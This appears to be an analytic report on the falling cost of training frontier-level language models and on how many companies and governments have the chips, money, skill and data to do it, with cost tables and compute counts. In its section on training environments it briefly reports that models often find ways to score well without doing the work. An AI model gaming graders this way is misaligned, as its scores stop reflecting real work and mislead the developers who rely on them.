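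Evidence from the price of using models, rather than training them, points back towards 3× a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5× to 10× a year. About 3× remained after restricting the data to open-weight models, where competition keeps prices near cost, and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the agreement between this figure and the pre-training estimate as support for both. That support is weaker than it looks, because a developer can make a model cheaper to use by spending more on training it. The variation in the rate across capability levels is more useful here, because GPT-4's level is now a low one. The price fell 31× a year for models with the highest scores on a test of graduate-level science, but only 1.7× for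 those with the lowest scores.

Policy papers have adopted the full range of estimates. *The Closing Window* (2026), which studies whether governments could restrain advanced AI by monitoring large computing clusters, cites a range of 3× to 60× a year and notes that a legal threshold set in FLOP would have to fall at the same rate. After two years, the threshold would be 1/9 of its original value at the low rate and 1/3,600 at the high rate.

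### Whether a small developer gets the gains

A falling Q helps newcomers only if they can use whatever made it fall. A rate of 10× a year would require a millionfold improvement over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, but Ho's essay points out that DeepSeek-V3's architecture does not look a million times better than GPT-2's.

Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Early developers used barely filtered web pages, while later ones filter heavily, pay experts to write examples and generate synthetic text with stronger models. Patel and Han (2026) tested this idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. At 10^19 FLOP,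 the newest data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, data and recipe improvements cut it by a factor of only 1.57 a year, about half the usual figure.

That may be too low, because the largest runs were about two million times smaller than GPT-4's, the tests were easy multiple-choice questions, and the experiment left out expert-written and synthetic data. But everything the experiment used was free to download, so 1.57× is a reasonable lower bound on what an outsider gains from public progress alone. Part of the gap between 1.57× and 10× comes from things money can buy, such as training data written and checked by people. Surge AI, which sells such data, had yearly revenue above $1 billion by August 2025.

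The other answer is that the gains appear only at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reversed the improvements in a modern language model one after another to see how much compute each had saved. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a gain of 21.7× over the LSTM, the kind of network researchers used before the Transformer, the design behind today's models. The actual combined gain was 7.9×. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested factors, the total stayed under 100×, compared with the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues had found for 2012 to 2023.

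They argue that the missing factor comes from improvements whose value grows with the size of the run. In their experiments, the Transformer needed 7.9× less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29× less to reach a better one. Extending the trend to the size of a typical notable model in 2023 gives a saving of 352×. The switches to the Transformer and to the Chinchilla law account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured in logarithms. The extrapolation is bold, since it goes several orders of magnitude past their largest experiment and their models had at most 29 million weights. If it is right, large developers have gained a factor of tens of thousands from better algorithms, while small ones have gained little more than they did from better chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) examines the extreme case, in which the available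 compute limits how far better algorithms can raise capability.

OpenAI built GPT-4 as a Transformer and released it a year after DeepMind published the Chinchilla law. If those two changes produced most of the historical 3× a year improvement, a newcomer gets no further saving from them, and any savings since 2023 must have come chiefly from data, post-training and the outputs of stronger models. Those savings have been large, as Scher's lines show, but their sources have little to do with the trend that Ho and colleagues measured, so there is no strong reason to expect the same rate to continue.

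### The price of a run to GPT-4's level

At 40% utilization, an H100 performs about 1.44 × 10^18 useful operations an hour. Forty percent is realistic for a competent team; the volunteer group EleutherAI reached 38% in 2022, and Google reached between 46% and 58%, depending on the measure, on the chips that trained its PaLM model. At that rate, GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 15 million H100-hours. March 2023 to December 2026 is 3.75 years, so cutting the hours by a factor of r each year divides them by r^3.75 over the whole period. The table shows the cost of the final run alone (K = 1) at the two October rental prices.

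| Software progress per year | Compute needed now (FLOP) | H100-hours | At $2.74 an hour | At $3.53 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 × 10^25 | 15 million | $40 million | $51 million |
| 2× | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.1 million | $3.0 million | $3.8 million |
| 3× | 3.4 × 10^23 | 240,000 | $650,000 | $840,000 |
| 10× | 3.7 × 10^21 | 2,600 | $7,100 | $9,200 |
| 20× | 2.8 × 10^20 | 190 | $530 | $680 |

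Thousands of actors could build the model if it costs $650,000, and millions could if it costs $7,100, so the two estimates are worth checking against real models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, scores about 85% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, where GPT-4 scored 86%, and it is much better than GPT-4 at mathematics. Training it took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly as much as GPT-3. That is 215,000 H100-hours, which would now cost $590,000 to $760,000. The extrapolation at 10× a year implies that a model of GPT-4's quality needs only an 80th of that compute. Since compute is about 6 × n × d, that is enough to train some 600 million weights on a trillion words or pieces of words, and a model that small could not store most of what GPT-4 knew.

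Scher's data suggest that Ho's rate of 10× a year is a fair description of the first two years and four months after GPT-4's release. GPT-4 scores 21.5 on the index, so the relevant line is the one for a score of 20, which falls 8.6× a year. Applied to GPT-4's compute, that rate gives about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP in July 2025, when the last of the record-setting models came out. The problem is assuming the same rate for another 17 months, when the easy early savings are gone and the models are already small.

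The slowdown is clear over a longer period. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, built nanochat, a small open project that can train a model to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. He estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 on GPT-2 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, notes that this 600-fold fall took seven years and divides it roughly into 6× from cheaper hardware, 8× from better data, 5× from better learning algorithms and 2.5× from code that uses the chips more fully. The breakdown is described in the essay as guesswork, but the total is sound. It averages 2.5× a year, including the gains from hardware. If software alone had cut the cost by 10× a year, matching GPT-2 would now cost less than a cent.

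A final run to GPT-4's level in December 2026 therefore probably takes between 10^23 and 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost between about $200,000 and $4 million, with $600,000 to $850,000 as the middle of the range. The old 3× rate gives a similar estimate, but partly by coincidence, because progress was at first faster than 3× and has probably slowed since. The lower end also depends on stronger models, because some of the cheapest entries on Scher's lines, and quite possibly gpt-oss-20b, learned from a larger model's output. The recorded training compute for a small model excludes the compute used for its teacher. An analyst who uses the fastest rates and later adds a separate group of actors who could reach this level by distillation therefore counts the same saving twice.

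### The price of a run of Grok 3's size

This dispute doesn't affect the Grok 3 example, which starts from a fixed amount of compute. At 40% utilization, 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 320 million H100-hours, which cost $880 million at the lower October rental price and $1.1 billion at the higher one.

If rents followed Epoch AI's trend for hardware, the cost of renting chips for the run would halve in about 20 months. But rents rose in the past year, and at the H100 rents of late 2025 the same run would have cost something like $550 million. Hardly anyone would pay these rents for a job this large. Under the assumption behind the GPT-3 estimates, a company that owns its chips might pay as little as 30% of the advertised rate, which would put the final run at around $340 million. But the company has to buy the chips first, so the money it needs at the start is closer to the price of the whole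 cluster. The $4 billion cluster behind Grok 3 cost several times as much as the run, because xAI was paying for years of use and the run took only part of that time.

### Final runs and total costs

Most published training costs are for the final run. The best known comes from the DeepSeek-V3 technical report, in which DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the total was $5.576 million. The GPU-hour count is plausible, since Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP for the model implies an ordinary utilization of about 34%. Many people took the total as the price of building a model like DeepSeek-V3, although DeepSeek stated that it excluded earlier research and experiments on the design, algorithms and data.

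In the formula, DeepSeek reported Q × C × D ÷ U and left out K. An experienced developer's K is between 2 and 5. It was about 3.5 for OPT-175B and 4 for GPT-3, so a project like DeepSeek's would more plausibly cost $17 million to $22 million in computing. A group learning to train large models from scratch might reach a K of 10. EleutherAI's K for GPT-NeoX-20B was only about 1.5, but its members had just trained several smaller models of the same kind, and the cost of that work should be counted too. The same applies to DeepSeek, which had trained a line of earlier models before V3.

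The headline figure is based on renting the chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for about two months, and a company that wanted to buy that many at roughly $30,000 each would need about $60 million, ten times the headline figure, before it could start. Renting avoids that expense if somebody has the chips to rent out. Neither the headline figure nor the formula covers salaries or the purchase of data.

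The same correction applies to a model at GPT-4's level. If the final run costs $600,000 to $850,000, the computing budget is about $2 million to $3 million for an experienced team and $6 million to $8.5 million for a first-time team. For a run of Grok 3's size, the budget is at least $1.8 billion, even at the lower October rental price and with a K of 2. Thousands of companies and most governments could afford the GPT-4-level budget. Only the richest companies and states could afford the Grok 3 budget, and even they would have to find the chips.

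## Counting who has enough computing power

An organization with the money for a training run still needs enough chips, all working on the same job at the same time. The number follows from quantities already in the cost formula:

N = Q ÷ (S × U × T)

Q and U are the training compute and the utilization, as before. S is a chip's rated speed and T is the length of the run in seconds. For the H100, S is about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual precision for training. At 40% utilization, one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days. Training GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25 FLOP) in that time would therefore take about 6,800 H100s, and training Grok 3 (4.6 × 10^26 FLOP) would take about 150,000.

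The 90-day training time is a choice, and a developer willing to wait a year would need fewer chips, about 1,700 for a run the size of GPT-4's or 37,000 for one the size of Grok 3's. Competitors would probably have overtaken the model by the time it was finished, though. The formula covers only the final run, because earlier experiments are smaller jobs that don't have to share one cluster.

Matching GPT-4's ability now takes far fewer chips. If the final training run needs between 10^23 and 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, it would occupy between 30 and 520 H100s for 90 days. With software progress of 3× a year, it would take about 110 H100s, or 14 standard eight-chip servers. Many university departments have that much, so computing power no longer limits the count at GPT-4's level. An actor with none of the improvements since 2023, such as an isolated state programme working from old methods, would still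 need the 6,800 H100s.

### The world's stock and its largest sites

Analysts express mixed fleets of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI divides a chip's rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, so Google's TPUv7, which is about 2.3 times as fast, counts as about 2.3 H100e. An H100 runs half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, but the conversion is also accurate for 16-bit work if the other chip slows down in the same proportion. For chips with no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed, so they count for about half of what they could contribute to a 16-bit run.

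Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had around 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimated in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, so the stock is probably near 50 million H100e now. A three-month training run of Grok 3's size would use about 0.3% of that stock, and one of GPT-4's size would use about 0.014%.

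The largest single sites are also much bigger than either run requires. Epoch AI estimates these capacities:

| Site | Owner | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceX | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 |

Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data center could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size a month in December 2025. Those runs total 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly more than the training run for Grok 3, so this one site could have repeated the largest known training run of February 2025 every month. Lee expected another Microsoft site, in Wisconsin, to manage more than 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027.

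Nobody is known to have had a single site two years ago that could finish a training run of Grok 3's size in 90 days. Epoch AI found that the largest known site had 80,000 H100e in August 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3, and that the record has doubled about every seven months.

### How analysts estimate who has what

Nobody publishes a register of AI chips, so every figure for a company or a country is an estimate.

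Most estimates start from sales. Nvidia reports its revenue from data center chips, and analysts use that to estimate how many of each chip it sold. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the Nvidia figures are the most reliable, because the company has also disclosed shipments of its two main chip generations. The least reliable are those for Trainium, the chip Amazon designs for its own data centers. Researchers then divide the chips among buyers using company disclosures, remarks on earnings calls and press reports of large purchases. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers, so weeks or months can pass before the chips are running. That delay explains at least part of the gap between the 20 million chips sold and the 16 million running.

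Epoch AI runs these calculations many times with different assumptions and reports a 90% range for each company. Checking whether two companies' ranges overlap is a misleading way to compare them, because part of the uncertainty is about how many chips Nvidia sold in total, and an error there would shift both estimates in the same direction.

A second approach estimates computing power from electricity use. OpenAI disclosed that it was using about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. An H100 draws roughly 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but is equivalent to 2.53 H100s. A megawatt therefore supports about 690 H100e if the chips are H100s or 1,210 if they are GB200s, so the estimate depends on the mix. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's mix followed Nvidia's sales and estimated that it had 1.74 million H100e, with a range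 of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

Cloud spending provides a check on the estimates from electricity. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on rented computing in 2025, which implies 1.64 million H100e, very close to the estimate from electricity. The methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending implies 506,000 H100e and electricity implies 384,000. For Anthropic, they conflict. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or it may pay less for the Amazon and Google chips that make up much of its fleet. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic, a little over a million H100e, relies mainly on the memo from OpenAI, a competitor.

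Researchers estimate the computing power of individual sites from satellite images and building permits, and these estimates can change. In November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, researchers cut their figure for a Huawei site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, from 89,000 H100e to 81,000 after revising their estimate of the number and type of chips there.

This uncertainty matters only for companies near a threshold, and an estimator should give the number of those companies as a range. A company with a million H100e is far above 150,000 under any interpretation.

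### Owning, renting and using

Epoch AI found that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, often called the hyperscalers, owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the company that owns them, so a list of the largest owners leaves out two of the most capable AI developers.

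A company that owns chips may have little computing power left for its own models. Google divides its chips among its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, its search and advertising systems, and outside customers, including competitors. Oracle rents out most of what it has. Meta has no cloud business, but it uses large models to choose the posts and advertisements people see, and it rents extra capacity from Google and CoreWeave. Epoch AI could not determine which of these uses takes the most chips across the hyperscalers.

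The owner and the user of a cluster can quickly become different companies, as happened with Colossus 1. xAI built the Memphis cluster and trained Grok 3 on it. SpaceX has since bought xAI, and Epoch AI now lists SpaceX as the cluster's owner and Anthropic as its user.

The best rule for counting possible builders is to credit chips to whoever decides what runs on them, usually the renter during a contract and the owner afterwards. This rule excludes from a developer's total the chips that cloud companies use to sell access to its models. For example, Microsoft has run OpenAI's models for its own customers on capacity that may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet, and OpenAI probably cannot use those chips for research.

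### Companies in each tier

All five hyperscalers and SpaceX own far more than 150,000 H100e each. Owners other than the hyperscalers, including SpaceX, held 29% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, or just under 6 million H100e. That is enough for at most 38 owners to have 150,000 each, but the stock is divided very unevenly. CoreWeave almost certainly has at least 150,000, and four or five of the largest Chinese technology companies probably do too, which would bring the total to about 12 owners.

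Crediting chips to their users changes which actors are on the list more than how many there are. It removes Oracle and CoreWeave, which in this market mainly rent computing power to others, and adds OpenAI and Anthropic. That leaves seven American actors (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX) and the Chinese companies.

Others could join them by renting. A final run of Grok 3's size would cost about a billion dollars at market rents, and hundreds of companies earn more than that in a year. If the world's stock of chips grew from 20 to 50 million H100e during 2026, chipmakers were adding about 80,000 a day, and two days' output would be enough for the run. But large developers reserve capacity years ahead, so a newcomer would have to sign a long contract or outbid someone who already has one. A few dozen companies could probably rent enough with a year's notice and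 a willing seller.

By the same arithmetic, at most about 850 owners outside the hyperscalers could each have 6,800 H100e, and the true number is probably in the low hundreds. Renting that many chips for 90 days costs $40 million to $50 million, which thousands of companies could afford.

The table gives rough counts, with the owner figures as of the end of 2025.

| Actors able to supply | 30–520 H100e (GPT-4's ability today) | 6,800 H100e (GPT-4's original run) | 150,000 H100e (a run of Grok 3's size) |
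|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, from chips they own | thousands | low hundreds | about 12 |
| Companies, by renting | tens of thousands | thousands | a few dozen, with notice |
| Governments, from machines they own | dozens | at least three | none known |

### States

Counting states is harder because a chip can be in one country, belong to a company from another and do work for a customer in a third.

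Location is the easiest to measure. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, so customs records show where they go next. On that evidence, 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which used a list of known clusters, put the American share at 75% and the Chinese share at 15%.

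All other countries share the remaining 18%, about 3.6 million H100e at the end of 2025. Divided evenly, that would give 24 countries 150,000 each. But computing power is divided no more evenly among countries than among companies, so perhaps ten countries is more realistic.

Few of those ten governments could order a training run on the chips inside their borders. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) separates the AI supply chain activities on a country's territory from those of companies headquartered there. Swiss-based companies hold nine positions in the chain, but only one is on Swiss soil. Vietnam has four on its territory and one through its own companies. The report concludes that neither hosting an activity nor being home to the company behind it is enough to give a government control. If an American company owns the chips in a Malaysian data center, the data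 center is subject to Malaysian law, but the company can cut off a customer's access from abroad, and the US government can refuse to license replacement chips.

National "sovereign AI" projects don't change this much, because companies appear to own most of them, according to Epoch AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that governments' and universities' share of computing power had shrunk as companies built faster.

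Most of the machines that governments own are scientific supercomputers. El Capitan, which the US Department of Energy built for nuclear weapons research, has about 44,000 AMD processors, each roughly equal to an H100. Germany's JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of similar speed, and Switzerland's Alps has nearly 11,000. All three could do a training run the size of the original GPT-4's within 90 days, while Britain's Isambard-AI, with 5,448 chips, would need about 110 days. A run the size of Grok 3's would take El Capitan about ten months and JUPITER a year and a half, and the scientists who normally use them would have to stop work during that time. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. That is about 250,000 H100e, enough for a run the size of Grok 3's, but the department planned Solstice as a partnership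 with Nvidia and Oracle and intended to share it with industry.

A government can also direct private companies, by contract or by emergency powers. Only the United States and China have companies that clearly hold enough chips for a training run of Grok 3's size. Perhaps ten countries host enough chips, and no government is known to have owned enough outright at the end of 2025. Which of these counts is relevant depends on the question. For concerns about secret military models, for instance, it is the number of countries whose governments can direct enough chips.

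### China and the export limits

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. The controls affect the count by limiting both how many chips Chinese developers have and how many they can put in one place.

A tenth of the world's stock of AI computing power was about 2 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025 and is perhaps 5 million now. China has 18% of the world's AI chips by number, as 何 noted, but many of them are slower models, either made in China or designed by Nvidia to comply with American export rules. Measured by rated speed, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, though this measure may overstate Huawei's contribution.

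These figures leave out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, which would raise the 2025 total by roughly a fifth. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026) cites a forecast that Chinese customers would have remote use of about 1 million H100e in foreign data centers in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. According to Epoch AI, American rules have generally allowed remote use, subject to screening against sanctions lists and limits on what customers may use the chips for. Customs records count the rented chips under the host country.

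So China as a whole has many times the 150,000 H100e that a run of Grok 3's size needs. The tighter limit is how much of that computing power is at any one site. Horinger has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and some older ones, which together equal only 81,000 H100e. A run of Grok 3's size there would take more than five months at 40% utilization. Epoch AI projects that the site will eventually have 141,000 H100e, which would shorten the run to a little over three months. Data on China are also limited. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated China's total as a lower bound when they charted the world's AI clusters, and they left China out of their chart of planned construction.

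Policy can change these numbers quickly. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that filling China's orders for Nvidia's H200 chips would give Chinese laboratories about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture in a year. But the rule that allowed those sales requires exporters to certify that they will not reduce supply to American customers. The Commerce Department has since introduced another rule, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes American companies and officials clamping down on methods that Chinese developers had long used.

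Reasonable estimates of the number of Chinese actors with enough computing power for a training run of Grok 3's size range from zero to five. An estimator gets zero by counting only single sites inside China that could finish the run in 90 days and assuming that no large undisclosed site exists, and gets five by allowing foreign rentals, a longer run or a run split between sites. Adding the seven American companies brings the total to seven to 12 actors, not counting anyone who might rent computing power for the run. At GPT-4's level, export limits hardly affect the count, because the few hundred H100e needed are easy to get legally in China.

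### Does a threefold price fall admit ten times as many actors?

Analysts without data on every possible builder sometimes estimate the count from the distribution of wealth. Wealth roughly follows a power law, in which the number of actors with more than x dollars is proportional to x^−α. If the price of a training run falls by a factor of 3, the number of actors who can afford it grows by a factor of 3^α. If α is about 2.1, each threefold fall in price means about ten times as many actors can afford the run.

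The tiers above show that the rule cannot hold for chip ownership. The two runs differ in size by a factor of 22. Given 12 owners with 150,000 H100e, an exponent of 2.1 predicts about 7,800 owners with at least 6,800. Together they would need at least 53 million H100e, more than twice the world's stock when the owners were counted. At most about 860 owners, including hyperscalers, could have had 6,800 each, so the exponent can't be above 1.4 over this range. At that exponent, cutting the number of chips required to a third would give at most 4.5 times as many owners with enough chips.

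Renters need money rather than chips, so the rule might suit them better. But the sizes of American firms, measured by number of employees, follow a power law with an exponent close to 1. With that exponent, a threefold fall in price would triple the number of actors. Estimates of the exponent for the personal wealth of the very rich are often nearer 1.5, which would give about a fivefold rise. A tenfold rise would require large fortunes to be much rarer, relative to middling ones, than they are. A rise that large could still happen over a narrow range of prices where many organizations have similar budgets, because a power law describes only the top of the distribution.

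The number of actual builders has grown far more slowly than any of these factors would suggest. About 16 developers had beaten GPT-4 on Arena's ranking by the end of 2024, and about 27 had by November 2026. If software progress was 3× a year, the compute needed fell about eightfold over that period. The shortcut therefore predicts roughly 80 times as many actors, but the count rose by a factor of only 1.7. However, Arena's ranking includes only developers that built such a model, not all those that could have. A better working assumption is that the number of actors that could afford to build one grows by a factor of 3 to 5, rather than 10, each time the price falls threefold.

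### Where a count of chips misleads

Chips that are answering users' questions are not available for training. This matters little for the largest owners. OpenAI, for example, would need under a tenth of its 1.74 million H100e for a run of Grok 3's size. An owner with 200,000 H100e would need three-quarters of its chips for three months, and would lose whatever those chips were earning. Owners with barely enough chips are therefore the most likely to drop out of the count, and an estimator could reasonably count only those with two or three times the number the run needs.

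An owner's chips also need fast connections to each other, because they exchange results constantly during pre-training and slow connections lower utilization. Epoch AI's definition of a data center includes buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network joins them. A company might own 150,000 chips spread across a dozen cities and have no site where it could do the run. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes training across several buildings and campuses as a growing focus for the industry. As this kind of training improves, the number of owners able to do the run gets closer to the number with enough chips in total.

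Actors that rent computing power need a provider willing and able to serve them. A cloud company may have to refuse a customer on a sanctions list, may not want to help a competitor, or may have sold its capacity years ahead. Six or seven companies control most of the large sites, so refusals by a few of them, or a single US government order, could remove many of the "few dozen" potential renters at once. The low tier is much less exposed to this risk, because hundreds of small providers can supply a hundred chips.

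Post-training raises the count. In reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, most of the computing can go into producing the answers, and separate machines can do that with only occasional communication. As developers move more of their compute from pre-training to this stage, scattered chips, older chips and chips left idle overnight become more useful. An actor without a 150,000-chip cluster might still carry out a run of the same total size if much of it were reinforcement learning. This particularly helps Chinese developers, who have millions of H100e but no known site in China large enough for such a cluster.

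## Adjusting for skill, data and willingness

Most of the companies that could rent enough chips to match GPT-4 have never trained a language model. Counting them all as builders assumes that they have the engineers and training data, and that they will all choose to build a model. Counts based on money and chips are therefore upper limits, and the estimator has to reduce them by a stated amount.

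### The talent factor

Three terms in the cost formula depend partly on who does the training: utilization (U), overhead (K) and the discount on chips (D). Together they make up a "talent factor":

F = U ÷ (K × D)

The computing budget is then B = Q × C ÷ F, so a team with half the talent factor needs twice the money.

For GPT-3 in 2022, Q × C was about $800,000. A developer with $1 million needed an F of about 0.8, which only the top laboratories could reach, since a K of 2 means getting the full-size run right almost at the first attempt. A developer with $3 million needed about 0.27, which a start-up could have reached with four engineers who had each spent a year training models with billions of weights. With $10 million, an F of about 0.08 was enough, and four people with two years of such experience between them could have reached it given more time.

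Teams of four such people with a $10 million budget are rare, because most skilled teams work for rich organizations. D also measures wealth more than skill, since data center owners get the largest discount regardless of how good their engineers are. An estimator should therefore judge U and K from a team's experience and D from its finances. Even then, the result is accurate only to within a factor of about two.

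OpenAI built GPT-3 with a core team of about 25 people in 92 days. Meta's replication, OPT-175B, took 11 people and 78 days. EleutherAI also tried to replicate GPT-3 but did not succeed. Two volunteers did most of the work on its largest attempt, GPT-NeoX-20B, using chips that the cloud company CoreWeave provided free. They reached a respectable utilization, but they had less than a third of GPT-3's training compute, and their model was worse. Under the Chinchilla law, published a month later, EleutherAI could have matched GPT-3 with barely more compute than it had used, given enough text. EleutherAI lacked compute and data more than engineering ability.

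The same tenfold range in F has very different effects on the two running examples. At the lower October rent, with software progress of 3× a year, Q × C is about $260,000 for GPT-4's level. Lowering F from 0.8 to 0.08 raises the required budget from about $330,000 to $3.3 million, which excludes few companies. For a run of Grok 3's size, it raises the required budget from about $440 million to $4.4 billion, which excludes nearly all of them.

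More recent evidence suggests that K is higher than the GPT-3 cases imply. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses stock-market filings by two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), and an earlier estimate for OpenAI. Final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing, 12.3% of Zhipu's and 22.6% of MiniMax's, which correspond to K values of about 10, 8 and 4.

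These figures cover a year of research, including unreleased models, so they overstate the cost of repeating one known result. Denain and Wu expected followers to have a lower K because they can skip experiments that the leaders have already done. MiniMax fits this expectation but Zhipu does not, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models. A K of 4 to 10 is reasonable for a company trying to keep up with its rivals, and the older range of 2 to 5 is reasonable for an experienced team copying a single model.

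### What has made training easier

Free software now replaces some of the skill needed in 2020. Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed, which split a model across many chips, helped EleutherAI, Meta and the BigScience project train their models. Later projects such as nanochat publish the whole process from raw text to working chatbot.

The fall in required compute has probably helped more, because large clusters are much harder to operate than small ones. *Reducing the Barriers to Entry for Foundation Model Training* (2024) assumes that each GPU fails about once in 950,000 hours. A cluster of 110 chips, enough to match GPT-4 today, would then lose about one a year, while a cluster of 150,000, the number for a run of Grok 3's size, would lose one every six hours. The paper estimates that better handling of such failures roughly halves the cost of training on 50,000 GPUs, with smaller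 savings on smaller systems. Engineering skill is therefore now a minor obstacle at GPT-4's level but still a serious one at Grok 3's scale.

AI models that write code may lower the barrier further. OpenAI aims to have autonomous AI researchers by March 2028, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share-sale filing as saying that Anthropic plans to have AI improve AI and expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Small teams can also rent coding agents, which should help most with well-documented work such as reproducing an old model. But the public figures for U and K either predate these agents or do not separate their effect, so any allowance for them is a guess.

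### A fast entrant and a disappointing run

Moonshot AI shows how quickly a newcomer can rise. In 2024 the Chinese start-up was struggling to raise its Series B at a valuation of around $2.5 billion, and by November 2026 it was worth $50 billion, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). Moonshot was not among the 18 organizations that Simon Willison counted as having a model better than GPT-4 at the end of 2024. By March 2026 its Kimi K2.5 model was good enough for Cursor to build a flagship product on it.

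A large budget and long experience do not guarantee a good result, as OpenAI found with GPT-4.5, its first model larger than GPT-4. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's spending on the final runs for its 2024 models, including GPT-4.5, at about $500 million. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. As tmychow recounts in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, it improved only slightly on GPT-4o and did worse than o3-mini, which was 50 times cheaper. A month and a half after the release, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model.

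GPT-4.5 was far better than the original GPT-4, so it fell short only by frontier standards. Even so, its shortfall suggests that, in the Grok 3 example, the number of actors able to complete a run of that size is a poor guide to how many would get a model worth the money.

### Training data and environments

Developers increasingly train models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and such tasks are not available ready-made on the web. The model works in an environment, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a code repository, where each task gives it a goal and a grader scores its attempt.

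Barber and Denain gathered views from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful replica of a complex product such as Slack costs about $300,000. Buyers who want exclusive use pay four to five times as much. At those prices, 10,000 non-exclusive tasks would cost $2 million to $20 million, and the computing to train on them would cost another $24 million if the start-up Mechanize is right that each task uses about $2,400 of it.

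Money alone is not enough, because badly made tasks waste the computing spent on them. Models often find ways to score well without doing the work, and builders need many rounds of testing to stop this. Tasks must also match the model's ability, because a model learns nothing from tasks it always passes or always fails. A newcomer with a weaker model therefore can't simply buy the tasks a leader uses. Several people told Barber and Denain that quality control was the main limit on growth. One founder said that lagging laboratories often prefer to train on examples of good solutions because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run.

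Estimates of what the leaders spend differ widely. Barber and Denain note that in September 2025 Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* put Anthropic's spending with vendors of coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year, likely to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Part of the gap may come from comparing a plan with signed contracts.

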